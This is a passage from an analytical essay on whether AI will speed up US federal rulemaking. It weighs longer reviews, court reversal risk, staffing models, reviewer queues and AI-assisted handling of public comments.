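When analysis takes less work, courts and senior officials may ask for more of it. Official documents were already getting longer before AI, as the Park Service's final rules did after 1975. People have complained that US environmental reviews are too long and too slow, and in 2023 Congress limited most full reviews to 150 pages and two years. The page limit doesn't count appendices, though, so an agency with AI could make those as long as it liked. Long documents don't necessarily cause delay, since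 a controversial project tends to produce both a long document and a long dispute.

AI could make this kind of growth hard to resist. An agency that had five months and three economists could reasonably tell a judge that it had studied only three alternatives. That answer would be weaker if the agency could have studied thirty in an afternoon. If judges come to reason this way, officials will finish each page sooner but spend as long on the whole review, particularly if someone senior has to read it.

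In *Ticking the Boxes*, Aida warns that AI could make procedures harder to simplify. The best argument for simplifying them is that they use up staff time that agencies need for other things. That argument gets much weaker once AI can satisfy the procedures with little staff time, and the existing steps may stay in place with less benefit than they have now. She also thinks the steps work partly because people carry them out. An official who has to write an answer to a good objection may change her mind as she writes, but an AI told to rebut every critic won't. Some of the mandated waiting could therefore become harder to remove, even though AI can finish the work done during that time in a day.

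Rules that agencies write with AI may also fare worse in court. Former federal officials have warned that courts could overturn them, and *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports concerns that AI could make decisions harder to explain and defend. A modest increase in defeats can cancel a large saving in time. Suppose AI cuts the hypothetical 48-month rule to 36 months but raises the chance that a court strikes it down from 10 to 30 percent. Suppose also that a defeat takes 18 months in court, after which the agency starts again and succeeds.

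Without AI: 48 + 0.1 × (18 + 48) = 54.6 months

With AI: 36 + 0.3 × (18 + 36) = 52.2 months

The agency saves 12 months on its first attempt but only 2.4 months on average once defeats are included. The Transportation Department's lawyer said of the rules it wants from Gemini, "We want good enough." This suggests that officials there may accept a higher risk of defeat. If AI made rules more careful instead, defeats could become less likely, and the agency would then save more than 12 months.

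### More drafts for the same reviewers

Within an agency, AI speeds up some people's work more than others'. Pieroni and Rossello Roig (2026), in *AI adoption in bureaucracies*, model an agency with two layers. In the lower layer, staff do routine work such as data entry and applying fixed rules, and AI can replace them:

routine work done = the smaller of *T* and (*aN* + *bA*)

Here *N* is the number of routine staff, *A* is the amount of AI, *a* and *b* are how much each gets done, and *T* is a ceiling on the routine work the agency can handle. In the upper layer, experts interpret the law and analyze policy, and AI helps them without replacing them:

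expert work done = *cE*(1 + *sA*)

*E* is the number of experts, *c* is how much work each does without AI, and *s* is how much AI helps. If there are no experts, no expert work gets done, however much AI the agency has.

In the model, elected politicians first limit how much AI an agency can use, and the agency's director then chooses how much to use within that limit. Politicians allow some AI only if the improvement in services outweighs its cost, the resistance from unions and other groups, and the political trouble caused by visible job changes. The model predicts that politicians will delay adoption before elections, and that an agency free to adjust its staff will employ fewer routine workers and more experts.

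The model describes staffing and does not include time, so any conclusion about speed is an inference. Once routine work reaches its ceiling, more AI frees clerks for other tasks but does not increase the amount of routine work done. Expert work can keep growing, but only as fast as politicians allow more AI and the agency hires more experts. Pieroni and Rossello Roig also calculate the agency's output by adding its routine and expert work together. This suits a whole agency but not a single rule, which needs both kinds of work.

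Faster work at one layer of staff can also lengthen the wait at the next. Suppose a reviewing lawyer is busy 60 percent of the time. In the simple queueing model, a draft then waits one and a half times as long as it takes her to review it. AI lets the staff below her send up three times as many drafts and lets her review each one twice as fast. She is now busy 90 percent of the time, and a draft waits as long as nine of her new, shorter reviews, or four and a half of the old ones. Each draft therefore waits three times as long as before, even though everyone is working faster.

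A second lawyer would fix this, and the model predicts that agencies will want to hire more experts as AI makes each expert more productive. But an agency can't hire a second minister, and it doesn't control staffing at the White House office that reviews significant rules. The Transportation Department's 30-day drafts would all go to that office. If many agencies copied the department's plan, the wait there could use up much of the time they had saved.

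Pieroni and Rossello Roig compare their model with staffing records from US federal agencies from 2019 to 2024. When an agency's workforce shifted toward occupations that AI could affect, its share of routine staff tended to fall and its share of experts to rise. They rate occupations by how much AI could in principle do in them, and stress that this doesn't show whether an agency used AI. The records fit the model's predictions about jobs, but we can't tell from them whether agencies that adopted AI got faster.

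### When AI can absorb the extra objections

Officials can use AI on the objections too. Erickson (2026), in slides for a meeting of Chesapeake Bay scientists, lists ways that staff do this or could. The tools can group duplicates, sort comments by theme, work out whether each one supports or opposes the proposal, and flag comments and citations that an AI wrote. One person Erickson quotes uses AI only as "kind of like an indexing tool" to find where to read, and not to describe what the letters contain.

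Officials' AI should work well against copies. Marcum and Paine note that the law doesn't require an agency to consider how many comments it receives, and that unique arguments are what count. Ten thousand copies of one letter therefore need little more than one answer. An objector's AI can word each copy differently, but officials' AI can probably recognize that they all make the same point. There are also only so many different points to make about a rule, so even a clever objector will eventually repeat what others have said.

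New points are harder to deal with, because someone at the agency has to decide whether each is right. Suppose officials spend eight hours on each of 100 different objections, or 800 hours in all. If AI does everything except one hour of judgment per objection, they need only 100 hours. If the objectors then use AI to raise 500 different objections, officials need 500 hours, which is still less than before. At 1,000 objections they need 1,000 hours, and the process is slower than when neither side used AI. In general, if people must do a share *h* of the work on each objection, AI saves time only if the number of different objections grows by a factor of less than 1/*h*. In this example *h* is one eighth, so AI saves time only if there are fewer than 800 objections.

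The size of that share depends partly on the law. It could be very small if courts let an agency rely on an AI summary that an official has checked, but it will stay large if judges insist, as Aida thinks the law intends, that officials themselves engage with the substance of the comments. In October 2026 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, asked the public how agencies should process comments. According to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, the Conference's study covers AI tools and how agencies develop responses, as well as how they sort comments.

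Agencies may also be able to keep fake comments out. Asking senders to prove who they are would have exposed much of the California campaign before the board voted, but it would also discourage some real people, such as workers who are afraid of their employer. Checking a small random sample, as the California agency did, takes little work and discourages almost nobody, but it only helps if the results reach the people voting before they vote.
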